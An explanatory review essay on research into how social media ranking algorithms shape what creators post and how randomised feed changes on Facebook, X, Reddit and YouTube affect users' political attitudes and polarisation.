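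A holiday could give someone both more to post and more likes, so Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment. They had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes and controlled how many likes each meme received. People waited about 11% longer between posts when each post received 0–9 likes than when it received 10–19. These results concern when people post and don't show whether likes change what they post.

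*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports a September 2021 experiment in which Twitter changed how it ranked tweets. The experiment included 4.9 million users. For two weeks, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of tweets from a random third of them by 16. These boosted users received 724 reactions on average, against 269 for the others, but the median was 8 in both groups, so most of the extra reactions went to a minority. Over the next two weeks, boosted users spent about 1% more time on Twitter than the others. Most people barely responded to extra reactions, while a few posted much more.

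Content producers on Facebook responded even more weakly. According to *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022), the company showed the posts of a random 2% of its producers to more of their followers. Those producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments, but posted only 0.19% more.

*Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) offers a likely reason for such weak responses: the first few reactions matter most. On Reddit, a site of mostly anonymous discussion forums, people whose post reached the top fifth for upvotes posted nearly three times as often for the next month. The first 20 upvotes made a large difference and the next 200 a modest one. The pattern was similar on TikTok.

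Srinivasan also ran an experiment in which bots added AI-written comments to randomly chosen Reddit posts. Receiving three comments led people to post 15% more over the next week. Receiving six had no effect on average, partly because other users were more likely to downvote the comments or accuse the commenters of being bots. Ranking may therefore influence newcomers, whom a little attention can persuade to keep posting, much more than established pages.

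*Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes how LinkedIn ranked its feed to direct more feedback to creators so that they would post again, without making the feed noticeably worse for readers. This kind of ranking is designed to increase how much people post, not to change what they say.

All these experiments gave some creators an advantage over others, so they don't show what would happen if a platform helped everyone. As Mummalaneni and colleagues point out, if Twitter had multiplied every tweet's score by 16, the order of the tweets would have stayed the same.

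### Whether attention changes what people post

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained software to recognise outrage using 26,000 hand-labelled tweets, then ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane.

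When someone's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares, they expressed 2–3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting. The researchers adjusted for how much the person tweeted, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week and how much feedback their other tweets got. The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

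This part of the study can't establish cause. For example, a two-day scandal could raise the likes for outrage on the first day and the amount of outrage on the second. The result held when the researchers allowed for events on particular days. Calm people leaving Twitter can't explain the result alone, because the analysis links people's feedback to their own later tweets. But people who care little about likes may have been more likely to quit before the study began. If so, the sample would overstate how much people in general respond.

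Brady and colleagues tested for a causal effect in two laboratory experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through an imitation Twitter feed, then chose thirty times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and people chose them more often as they went on. In the second, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and shifted towards those. Participants could not drop out of the comparison by losing interest in posting, so the shifts reflected learning. But the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can learn what a network rewards, but not how many would change their tone for likes alone.

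*How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* reports a field experiment on Reddit in which researchers anonymously gave the site's Gold Award to posts by 905 randomly chosen users, with no instructions. The recipients posted more often and at greater length, and their new posts were more like their earlier ones, especially the post that had received the award. An early version of the study, Burtch, He and colleagues' *Peer Awards Increase User Content Generation but Reduce Content Novelty* (2019), estimated that the award increased the chance of posting again by 6.6%. Because the awards were random, neither talent nor a change in who keeps posting can easily explain this repetition.

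Recognition doesn't always have this effect. *Novelty in Content Creation* reports a similar experiment on an art-sharing network, where artists who were given recognition at random went on to make work less like both their recognised piece and their past work. Artists may take praise as permission to experiment, or that community may value originality more.

People also pick up a tone from what they read. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev et al., 2022) reports an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of users for six weeks. Those users' own posts became less toxic, possibly because they had fewer insults to answer. A ranking algorithm could therefore make people's posts more toxic just by showing them more toxic posts, even if they never looked at their like counts.

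### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported on the results in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article that drew on leaked internal documents. Under the company's points system, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a substantial comment or reshare 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to improve users' well-being by encouraging contact between friends and family. According to the documents, another motive was that comments, likes and reshares had been falling throughout 2017.

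That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook executive to complain that the most divisive content was now doing best. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking the post or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had trouble finding an audience for its pieces on self-care and animals. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

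Political parties told Facebook much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and said it made the change because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

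This is the most direct evidence that a ranking change altered what professionals made, because the people who made the content explained their choices. But they also had something to gain from blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may want an excuse for it. The 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own posts. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the rise followed violent clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of it.

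Facebook's own data scientists found the complaints credible. They concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices, and proposed to stop favouring posts predicted to draw comments and reshares as they passed from user to user. Facebook made this change for civic and health content in spring 2020, after early tests had reduced the spread of false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it more widely if that substantially reduced "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), the company's measure of engagement between users. The 2018 change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users, which gave the company a reason to keep it despite staff warnings about what publishers were doing.

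*Metrics in action* (Mukerjee, Yang and Peng, 2023) examined 2.2 million Facebook posts by 29 US news outlets from 2015 to 2019. Engagement with a topic predicted how much an outlet covered it later, but the strength of this link varied widely across outlets and topics.

### Newspapers that write two headlines

Popular media chased audiences long before ranking software existed. "If it bleeds, it leads" is an old newsroom saying, and a Facebook spokesman pointed out to the Journal in reply that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. If readers reward slanted or upsetting news wherever they find it, publishers would supply it even without a ranked feed, and ranking is to blame only for what it adds.

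Newspapers often give the same article different headlines in print and online. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) compared print and online headlines for the same articles from eleven major US newspapers between 2017 and 2024. It measured slant by counting phrases typical of one party's speeches in Congress. The online headlines were more partisan and more negative than the print ones. Most papers leaned further left online, while The Wall Street Journal leaned further right.

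A gap like this could exist because online readers want something different from print readers. To test this, Shen looked at July 2022, when Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show less political content. Readers' tastes probably did not change that month, but the slant of online headlines quickly moved closer to that of print. The gap in negativity stayed the same. This evidence indicates that Facebook's ranking caused some of the partisan slant, while the negativity may owe more to readers' own tastes, as the Upworthy experiments suggest.

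Shen then built an economic model of readers, Facebook and newspapers. In this model, the ranking roughly tripled the reward for slanted posts compared with what readers' own preferences would have produced. Stopping the ranking from favouring slant would eliminate about 90% of the extra slant online. These figures are less certain than the change in headlines because they depend on the model's assumptions about how newspapers compete and plan ahead.

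The headlines may also have changed because Facebook was making news in general less visible in these years. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that user reactions to news posts from 40 news organisations fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to other pages rose. Editors may have stopped writing for Facebook because it no longer sent them readers, rather than because it had stopped rewarding slant. In either case, a ranking decision changed the headlines, which the objection about old media can't explain.

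### When creators specialise and when they converge

Critics say that feeds make all content look the same, and also that they split audiences into niches. Two groups of researchers used game theory to work out when each should happen. They looked for an equilibrium, where no creator can gain by making something else.

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) represents viewers and items as lists of numbers, as real recommenders do. The platform shows each viewer the item that suits them best. Creators want as many viewers as possible, but each item has a production cost of ‖p‖^β, where ‖p‖ is the item's overall quality and β sets how steeply the cost rises with quality.

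Suppose one viewer cares only about jokes and another only about facts. An item worth v to one of them costs v^β. An item worth v to both needs v of each ingredient, so its overall quality is √2 × v and its cost is 2^(β/2) × v^β. That cost covers two viewers, so the cost per viewer, relative to serving one alone, is

2^(β/2) ÷ 2

With β = 1 this comes to 0.71, so pleasing both viewers with one item costs less. With β = 4 it comes to 2, and a specialist has the advantage. The two options cost the same at β = 2. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, for this pair of viewers, creators can all settle on the same blend of jokes and facts when β is 2 or less, but must diverge when it is higher. They then spread out over many different blends rather than splitting into comedians and reporters. Specialists can also make a profit because they face less direct competition, whereas creators who all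 make the same thing compete their profits away.

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, held quality constant and varied the ranking system. In their model, the chance that a viewer is shown an item is proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is a "temperature" that controls how much the system explores by showing items other than the top-scoring one. If two items score 0.8 and 0.6, the higher-scoring one gets 88% of the showings when τ is 0.1, but only 55% when τ is 1.

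Hron and colleagues proved that creators do best by specialising when a recommendation algorithm explores little, meaning that it rarely shows viewers anything but the items it scores highest for them. An item ranked second is then almost never shown, so creators try to become some group's first choice. When the algorithm explores a lot, each small improvement in an item's score for a viewer brings a few more showings, so creators do best by appealing moderately to everybody. In this model, exploration therefore leads creators to make more similar material, even though engineers use it to show people more varied material.

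Both models assume that creators know exactly what the ranker rewards, and neither includes outrage. They still suggest how both complaints about feeds could be true. Creators might specialise in different subjects because viewers' interests differ, but adopt the same angry tone if the ranking favours posts that get comments and anger draws comments from every group of viewers.

Hron and colleagues also explain why companies' A/B tests can miss these effects. Creators post to both groups of viewers at once, and they take time to adapt. A test lasting a few weeks mostly measures how viewers react to posts made for the old ranking. Hron and colleagues propose simulating creators' responses before a launch. With such a simulation, Facebook would at least have known to look for those responses in 2018.

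### Generated posts made for money

Image generators have made this adaptation much easier. 404 Media's *Zuckerberg*, a report on Meta's October 2024 investor call, describes people filling Facebook with bizarre AI-generated posts to make money. According to the report, the posts spread because Meta's recommendation system puts strangers' content into users' feeds when doing so raises engagement. Other people built accounts by copying and clipping content that had done well on other networks.

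Posts that rarely succeed can still be worth making if they take little time to produce. Suppose one post in 1,000 goes viral and earns $200, while the rest earn nothing, so the average post earns 20 cents. Someone who makes six posts an hour by hand earns an average of $1.20 an hour. Someone who generates 500 an hour earns $100, as long as the extra posts don't crowd each other out. The person generating posts doesn't need to know what viewers like, because they can post hundreds of variations, see which one goes viral and generate more like it. Upworthy's editors did the same with about four headlines at a time, but they had to write each one.

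In this case people still decide what to generate and when to try something different, and the recommender only distributes the results, so ranking still affects content indirectly. Who keeps posting may also matter more here than what posters learn. A spammer whose pictures fail loses almost nothing by giving up, and those still posting are the ones whose pictures the ranking happened to favour.

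Zuckerberg told investors that he expected to add "a whole new category of content", made or summarised by AI, to Meta's feeds. Meta also said that improvements to its recommendations had raised time spent on Facebook by 8% and on Instagram by 6%. Those figures cover everything the feeds recommend, so they don't show whether viewers wanted the generated posts or would have spent just as long watching something else.

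## Experiments that changed people's feeds

The effect of ranking on viewers is easier to test than its effect on creators, because researchers can change one person's feed and leave everyone else's alone. Nearly all of the randomised trials below concern politics. They often measure affective polarisation, which means dislike of people who support the opposing political side. The usual tool is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a party from 0 to 100.

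Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. If views follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations moves someone at the middle of the group past about 1% of the others, and an effect of 0.12 moves them past about 5%.

### Ranked feeds against chronological ones

The best-known trial ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports what happened when a random group of consenting users was moved from the default ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil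 posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet their opinions on issues, affective polarisation and political knowledge did not differ significantly from those of users who kept the ranked feed. The samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 standard deviations.

Other trials in the collaboration reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources. These changes did not alter political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

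Facebook was changing the ranked feed used as the comparison while the trial was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had adopted temporary emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud. University College Dublin, where the senior author works, reported 63 changes, starting around the start of November 2020. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%. Facebook returned to its earlier practice in March 2021.

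This could reverse one of the trial's findings. Suppose the usual ranked feed produces 100 views of misinformation and a chronological feed produces 90. A 24% cut would bring the ranked feed down to 76. A trial during the emergency would then find that ranking reduces misinformation, even though ranking normally increases it.

Courthouse News reported that Guess's team stood by their conclusions. They said that their results applied to the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that their original paper had acknowledged that changes to the algorithm could matter. That is a fair reply, but it limits what the results can show about Facebook in an ordinary year. The finding of no effect on attitudes holds for late 2020 and is harder to extend to a period when the ranked feed carried more misinformation.

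A more general problem is that the trial took people off a ranked feed they already used, and stopping a ranked feed may not undo what starting one did. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching in both directions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited 4,965 active US users and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Around 1,200 had been using the chronological feed and the rest the ranked one. The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with similar users who did not switch.

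| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| All opinions on policy and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 (not significant) |
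| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, about 20% of those who stayed on it called the investigations unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not shift opinions in the opposite direction. A small sample can't explain this, because that half of the experiment had about three times as many participants and more precise estimates.

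To find the reason, Gauthier and colleagues examined what people saw and whom they followed. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts from news organisations made up only 11.3% of the ranked feed, compared with 26.7% of the chronological one, while posts from entertainment accounts and political activists were more common in the ranked feed. People who switched to the ranked feed also began to follow different accounts. At the end, 11.7% of them followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

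Posts from accounts a person follows also appear in the chronological feed, so the person keeps seeing them after turning ranking off. The researchers estimated that conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points (60%) higher among people who had switched ranking on. People who switched ranking off mostly kept the accounts they already followed, which would explain why their opinions didn't change. It could also explain the result on Facebook, where the participants had been using a ranked feed for years.

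This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence for the shift in opinion. The data on followed accounts for people who began on the chronological feed come from only about 550 users. Roughly 4 in 100 gained a conservative account and roughly 5 in 100 changed their view of the investigations, but we can't tell from these averages whether they were the same people. The people who had chosen the chronological feed before the trial were also slightly older, better educated and keener on news than the rest. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but a trait they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could still explain it. A cleaner test would start with people new to the platform, switch ranking on for a random half, and later switch it off for some of them.

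The shift also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. The experiment tested only one company's ranking algorithm, in one summer. An algorithm that promoted liberal posts, or sport, would presumably have had different effects.

### Less hostility in the feed

Switching people from a ranked feed to a chronological one changes many things at once. A more targeted experiment keeps the ranked feed but changes how many posts of one type people see. Researchers can do this without the platform's help by giving volunteers a browser extension that intercepts the feed, sends it to a server and displays it in a new order.

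Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used this method on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. *Science* published the final version in November 2025. For ten days, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans took part, and their feeds were unchanged for the first three. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to working across party lines. Posts containing at least four of these kinds counted as hostile or antidemocratic, and they made up 10.6% of what participants saw in the first three days.

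Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments at the same time. One moved hostile posts so far down the feed that people saw 91% fewer of them. The other added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own side, which raised exposure to hostile posts by 23%. After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs.

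Both results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect may be tiny. But two separate groups moved in opposite directions, each as predicted, which would be an odd coincidence if hostile posts had no effect. Participants also don't seem to have been guessing what the researchers wanted, since 74% said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X.

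Participants also answered short surveys inside the feed as they scrolled. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated themselves about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated themselves angrier and sadder by about the same amounts. These differences did not appear in the survey after the experiment. The earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X.

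That version equates the change in warmth to about three years of rising polarisation in the United States. The comparison shows the size of the effect but doesn't show how long it lasts. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the warmth could have disappeared as quickly as the anger.

A much longer trial goes some way to answering this. In Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the researchers changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might reduce hostility between political sides, took three of the entries and added two of their own. The sample consisted of 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' usual ranking. The five alternatives worked as follows:

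| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Change in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same and moves down insults, moral outrage and attacks on identity | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
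| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both sides to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five, affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. Support for partisan violence, empathy with opponents and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

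Stray and colleagues specified ten outcomes in advance. Even if the algorithms had no effect, ten independent outcomes would have a 40% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result. The estimates for all five algorithms pointed towards less polarisation, which is reassuring, but they count for less than five separate confirmations because they share a comparison group. The result also resembles earlier ones, including an experiment Stray and colleagues cite in which people subscribed to news outlets from the other political side and became about one degree less polarised.

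Participants with changed feeds spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. X's own ranking therefore wasn't maximising the time these users spent there. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, especially when the changes added news or stereotype-challenging posts, so people don't necessarily prefer a feed that makes them less hostile.

### Slanted video recommendations

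Critics of YouTube make a more dramatic claim than any of these trials tested. They say its recommendations lead viewers into one-sided "filter bubbles" or down "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme videos, and radicalise them.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total to test whether slanted recommendations polarize people. In the first three, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each time from a menu of four real YouTube recommendations. A random half got balanced menus, with two videos on each side of the issue, while the rest got menus with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched. People could skip ahead after 30 seconds,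 and the average session lasted 23 minutes.

Compared with balanced menus, the slanted menus lowered the liberal share of videos chosen by conservatives by 12 percentage points and raised it among liberals by 6 points.

People's opinions on the issue barely changed. The researchers scored each person's views from 0, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative, and could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04. Most comparisons showed no detectable change. The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted menus moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. Nearly all the effects on affective polarisation and trust in the media were indistinguishable from zero.

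A fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole directly by showing participants a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect on their opinions. Moderates' opinions did differ depending on whether they watched a liberal or a conservative series, so videos could persuade people in this setting and the survey could detect it. In the real recommendations the researchers collected, extreme videos led on average to slightly more moderate ones.

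These experiments are good evidence that an evening on YouTube does not commonly radicalise people, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they provide little evidence about the effects of years of use. The copy of YouTube used in the experiments also did not learn from each viewer's history, which is the main thing a real recommender does.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | What changed | Time with the changed feed | What moved |
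|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking switched off | 3 months | No attitude detectably |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched off | 7 weeks | No attitude detectably |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on | 7 weeks | Opinions on current issues |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | 1 week | Warmth towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap in warmth between parties |
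| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided menus | 23 minutes | Opinions, slightly, in one of four experiments |

Length of exposure doesn't separate the trials that found effects from those that didn't. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after a week, while Guess's team detected none after three months on Facebook.

The type of change made to the feed explains more of the difference in results. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party. Switching to a chronological feed is a less specific change. On Facebook it reduced uncivil posts but increased political and untrustworthy ones, and these effects may have offset each other. A researcher on echo chambers made a similar point in a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, saying that adjusting the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while targeting animosity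 has a measurable effect. The researcher also warned that Piccardi and colleagues had chosen a heated stage of a campaign and users whose feeds were already full of politics.

Previous use of the ranked feed also matters. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the feed was new only to people who switched ranking on. Those who switched it off had already experienced any initial effects of ranking, and they still followed the accounts they had found through it. People who quit a platform stop seeing those accounts too, which might be why Facebook users who leave for several weeks sometimes show political changes that users of a chronological feed don't.

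The choice of outcome may also help explain why the results differ. On X, seven weeks of ranking changed opinions about Trump's legal troubles and the war in Ukraine, but not party loyalty or affective polarisation. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may be easier to change, and that deeper political identities may take far longer than a few weeks. Guess's team might have found an effect if they had asked similar questions about that month's news, although Gauthier and colleagues' results for switching ranking off suggest otherwise.

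The experiments disagree less than they seem to. Stray and colleagues found an average effect of 0.027 standard deviations, slightly smaller than the Facebook and Instagram trial could reliably detect. So although people describe the first result as an effect and the second as no effect, the true effects could be the same size.

### Changed opinions and changed tastes

Stuart Russell's argument about recommenders concerned what people click on, but these trials mostly measured what people think. One can change without the other. Someone can come to enjoy angry political clips without changing their mind about the minimum wage, or change their mind about Ukraine and keep watching the same football highlights.

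Liu and colleagues came closest to testing tastes, because they recorded choices from menus whose contents they controlled. People given slanted menus watched more videos on the side they started with, but the greater supply of those videos is enough to explain the increase without any change in taste. Someone picking at random from slanted menus would match the opening video's side 75% of the time on the first choice, then 62.5%, 56.3% and 53.1%, because each menu favours the side of the last video watched. The average is about 62%, against 50% with balanced menus. This difference of 12 percentage points is as large as the shift among conservatives and twice the shift among liberals.

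A more informative comparison in the same data is between moderates who chose from balanced menus after starting with a liberal video and those who did so after starting with a conservative one. The opening video made no difference to the share of liberal videos they picked. This is a small version of the test that could separate a change in what people want from an increase in what they are shown, though a single video is very little exposure.

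The newly followed accounts on X are harder to interpret. People chose to follow them, and each follow keeps an account's posts coming for years. But the ranked feed may only have introduced people to accounts they would always have liked, without changing their tastes.

None of the trials ended by asking both groups to rate the same unfamiliar clips away from the platform. Such a test would add a few minutes to a final survey. Without it, these experiments can show that feeds change some opinions and some of what people watch, but not whether feeds change what people enjoy.

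### How much a slow effect could hide

A three-month trial that detects no effect may have missed one that takes years to build up. Daily use completes about half of its response to a ranking change in around a month. If attitudes and tastes respond as quickly, a three-month trial misses little, but it could miss a great deal if they respond more slowly.

Suppose an effect approaches its eventual size exponentially, and a trial can detect one as small as 0.03 standard deviations after three months, as the Meta trials could for affective polarisation.

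| Time to reach half the eventual effect | Share reached in 7 weeks | Share reached in 3 months | Eventual effect that reaches 0.03 in 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 67% | 88% | 0.03 |
| 6 months | 17% | 29% | 0.10 |
| 2 years | 5% | 8% | 0.36 |
| 5 years | 2% | 3% | 0.88 |

An experiment could easily miss any eventual effect smaller than the one in the last column. An effect of 0.36 standard deviations would be substantial, moving someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 64th. Nobody knows which row describes attitudes, let alone tastes.

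Stray and colleagues estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year. Even if feeds caused the whole rise, which is unlikely because it began decades before social media, three months of ordinary feeds would add only 0.15 degrees, a tenth of the effect that Stray and colleagues found with more than 9,000 people.

They argue that six months was probably long enough for the effects they measured to level off, because users adjust to a new feed within about three months. That is reasonable for habits such as how often people open an app, but less convincing for feelings about the other party, which have been forming since childhood.

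Another problem with trials that switch something off is that they measure how fast an old effect fades, which may have little to do with how large it was. If a feed changed someone over ten years, and half of that change would fade after two years without the feed, a three-month break would remove only 8% of the change. The result would look much the same as if the feed had never had any effect.

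### What changes when everyone's feed changes

A longer trial would still leave out effects that reach people through others. Let z be 1 if a person's own feed changes and 0 if it doesn't, and let s be the share of all users whose feeds change. Suppose the total effect on the person is

a × z + b × s

Here a is the direct effect of seeing different posts, and b is everything that comes from other people: what friends pass on after seeing their own feeds, what creators start to make, and how politicians and journalists adapt. In a trial with a few thousand volunteers among hundreds of millions of users, s is practically zero for both groups, so the difference between them is a. If the platform makes the same change for everyone, s becomes 1 and the effect is a + b.

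Stray and colleagues expect that changing everyone's feed would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, because less polarised people share less polarising material and creators might write more constructively if a popular ranking rewarded it. The complaints from BuzzFeed and European political parties after Facebook's 2018 ranking change suggest that creators do respond when everyone's feed changes. The experiment also changed feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on phones, so it probably underestimates even the direct effect of changing a person's own feed.

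But applying a change to everyone can also work against the effect measured in an experiment. For example, if Twitter had boosted every user in its experiment instead of a third of them, the extra reactions would have disappeared. Something similar could happen with Add News. A few thousand people reading more from reputable outlets has no effect on those outlets, but millions of new readers might tempt them to write headlines to do well in the feed.

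To measure b, an experiment would have to randomise whole groups, such as regions or language communities, and keep the change in place long enough for creators to notice. Browser extensions can't do this, but companies can, since they often introduce features in one country before another. The number of countries then limits the precision, even if each has millions of users. Facebook's July 2022 ranking change affected everyone at once, which allowed Shen to detect its influence on newspaper headlines but left no readers on the old feed for comparison.

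## Audit accounts and usage records

When an experiment would be unethical or impractical, researchers observe feeds as they are, using scripted audit accounts or usage records from real people. No ethics committee would let them fill a depressed teenager's feed with despairing videos for six months, for example, and a trial that followed people's tastes for ten years would be hard to run.

### What each method can identify

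*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes a typical script. Each account searches for one side of a political topic and watches 25 videos about it. After waiting a day, it scrolls through TikTok's main feed, the For You page, for an hour a day for 15 days, watching videos on its topic and skipping the rest after a second or two. Other audits vary the behaviour. The 30 accounts in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) began by searching either for expressions of distress or for help with it, then engaged with mental health videos, avoided them or watched passively.

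If two scripted accounts differ in only one behaviour, any difference between their feeds comes from the platform's response to that behaviour, apart from some randomness. An audit can therefore measure what a platform supplies to a given kind of user, but not how many people behave like the scripted accounts.

Unlike audit accounts, usage records come from real people, but what someone watches depends on both what the platform offered and what the person chose. For example, NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?* reports that, in viewing histories shared by users before the 2024 US election, men were 12.5% more likely than women to see videos about Donald Trump. Damon McCoy, who co-directs the project that held the data, said it was an open question how much of this came from the algorithm and how much from what people wanted.

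Even a record of every click on a recommendation would not show how much activity the recommendations caused. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. A simple count attributes the visit to the hat's page to the recommender, but a person shopping for winter clothes might have searched for a hat anyway. Counts of this kind attributed 10–30% of activity on shopping sites to recommendations, which was probably too high.

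### What engagement ranking added on Twitter

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues audited real people's accounts instead of inventing users. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations.

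| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | 0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, and they made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side. Overall, people liked the ranked tweets only very slightly more than the chronological ones, yet Twitter's own tests had found that users spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

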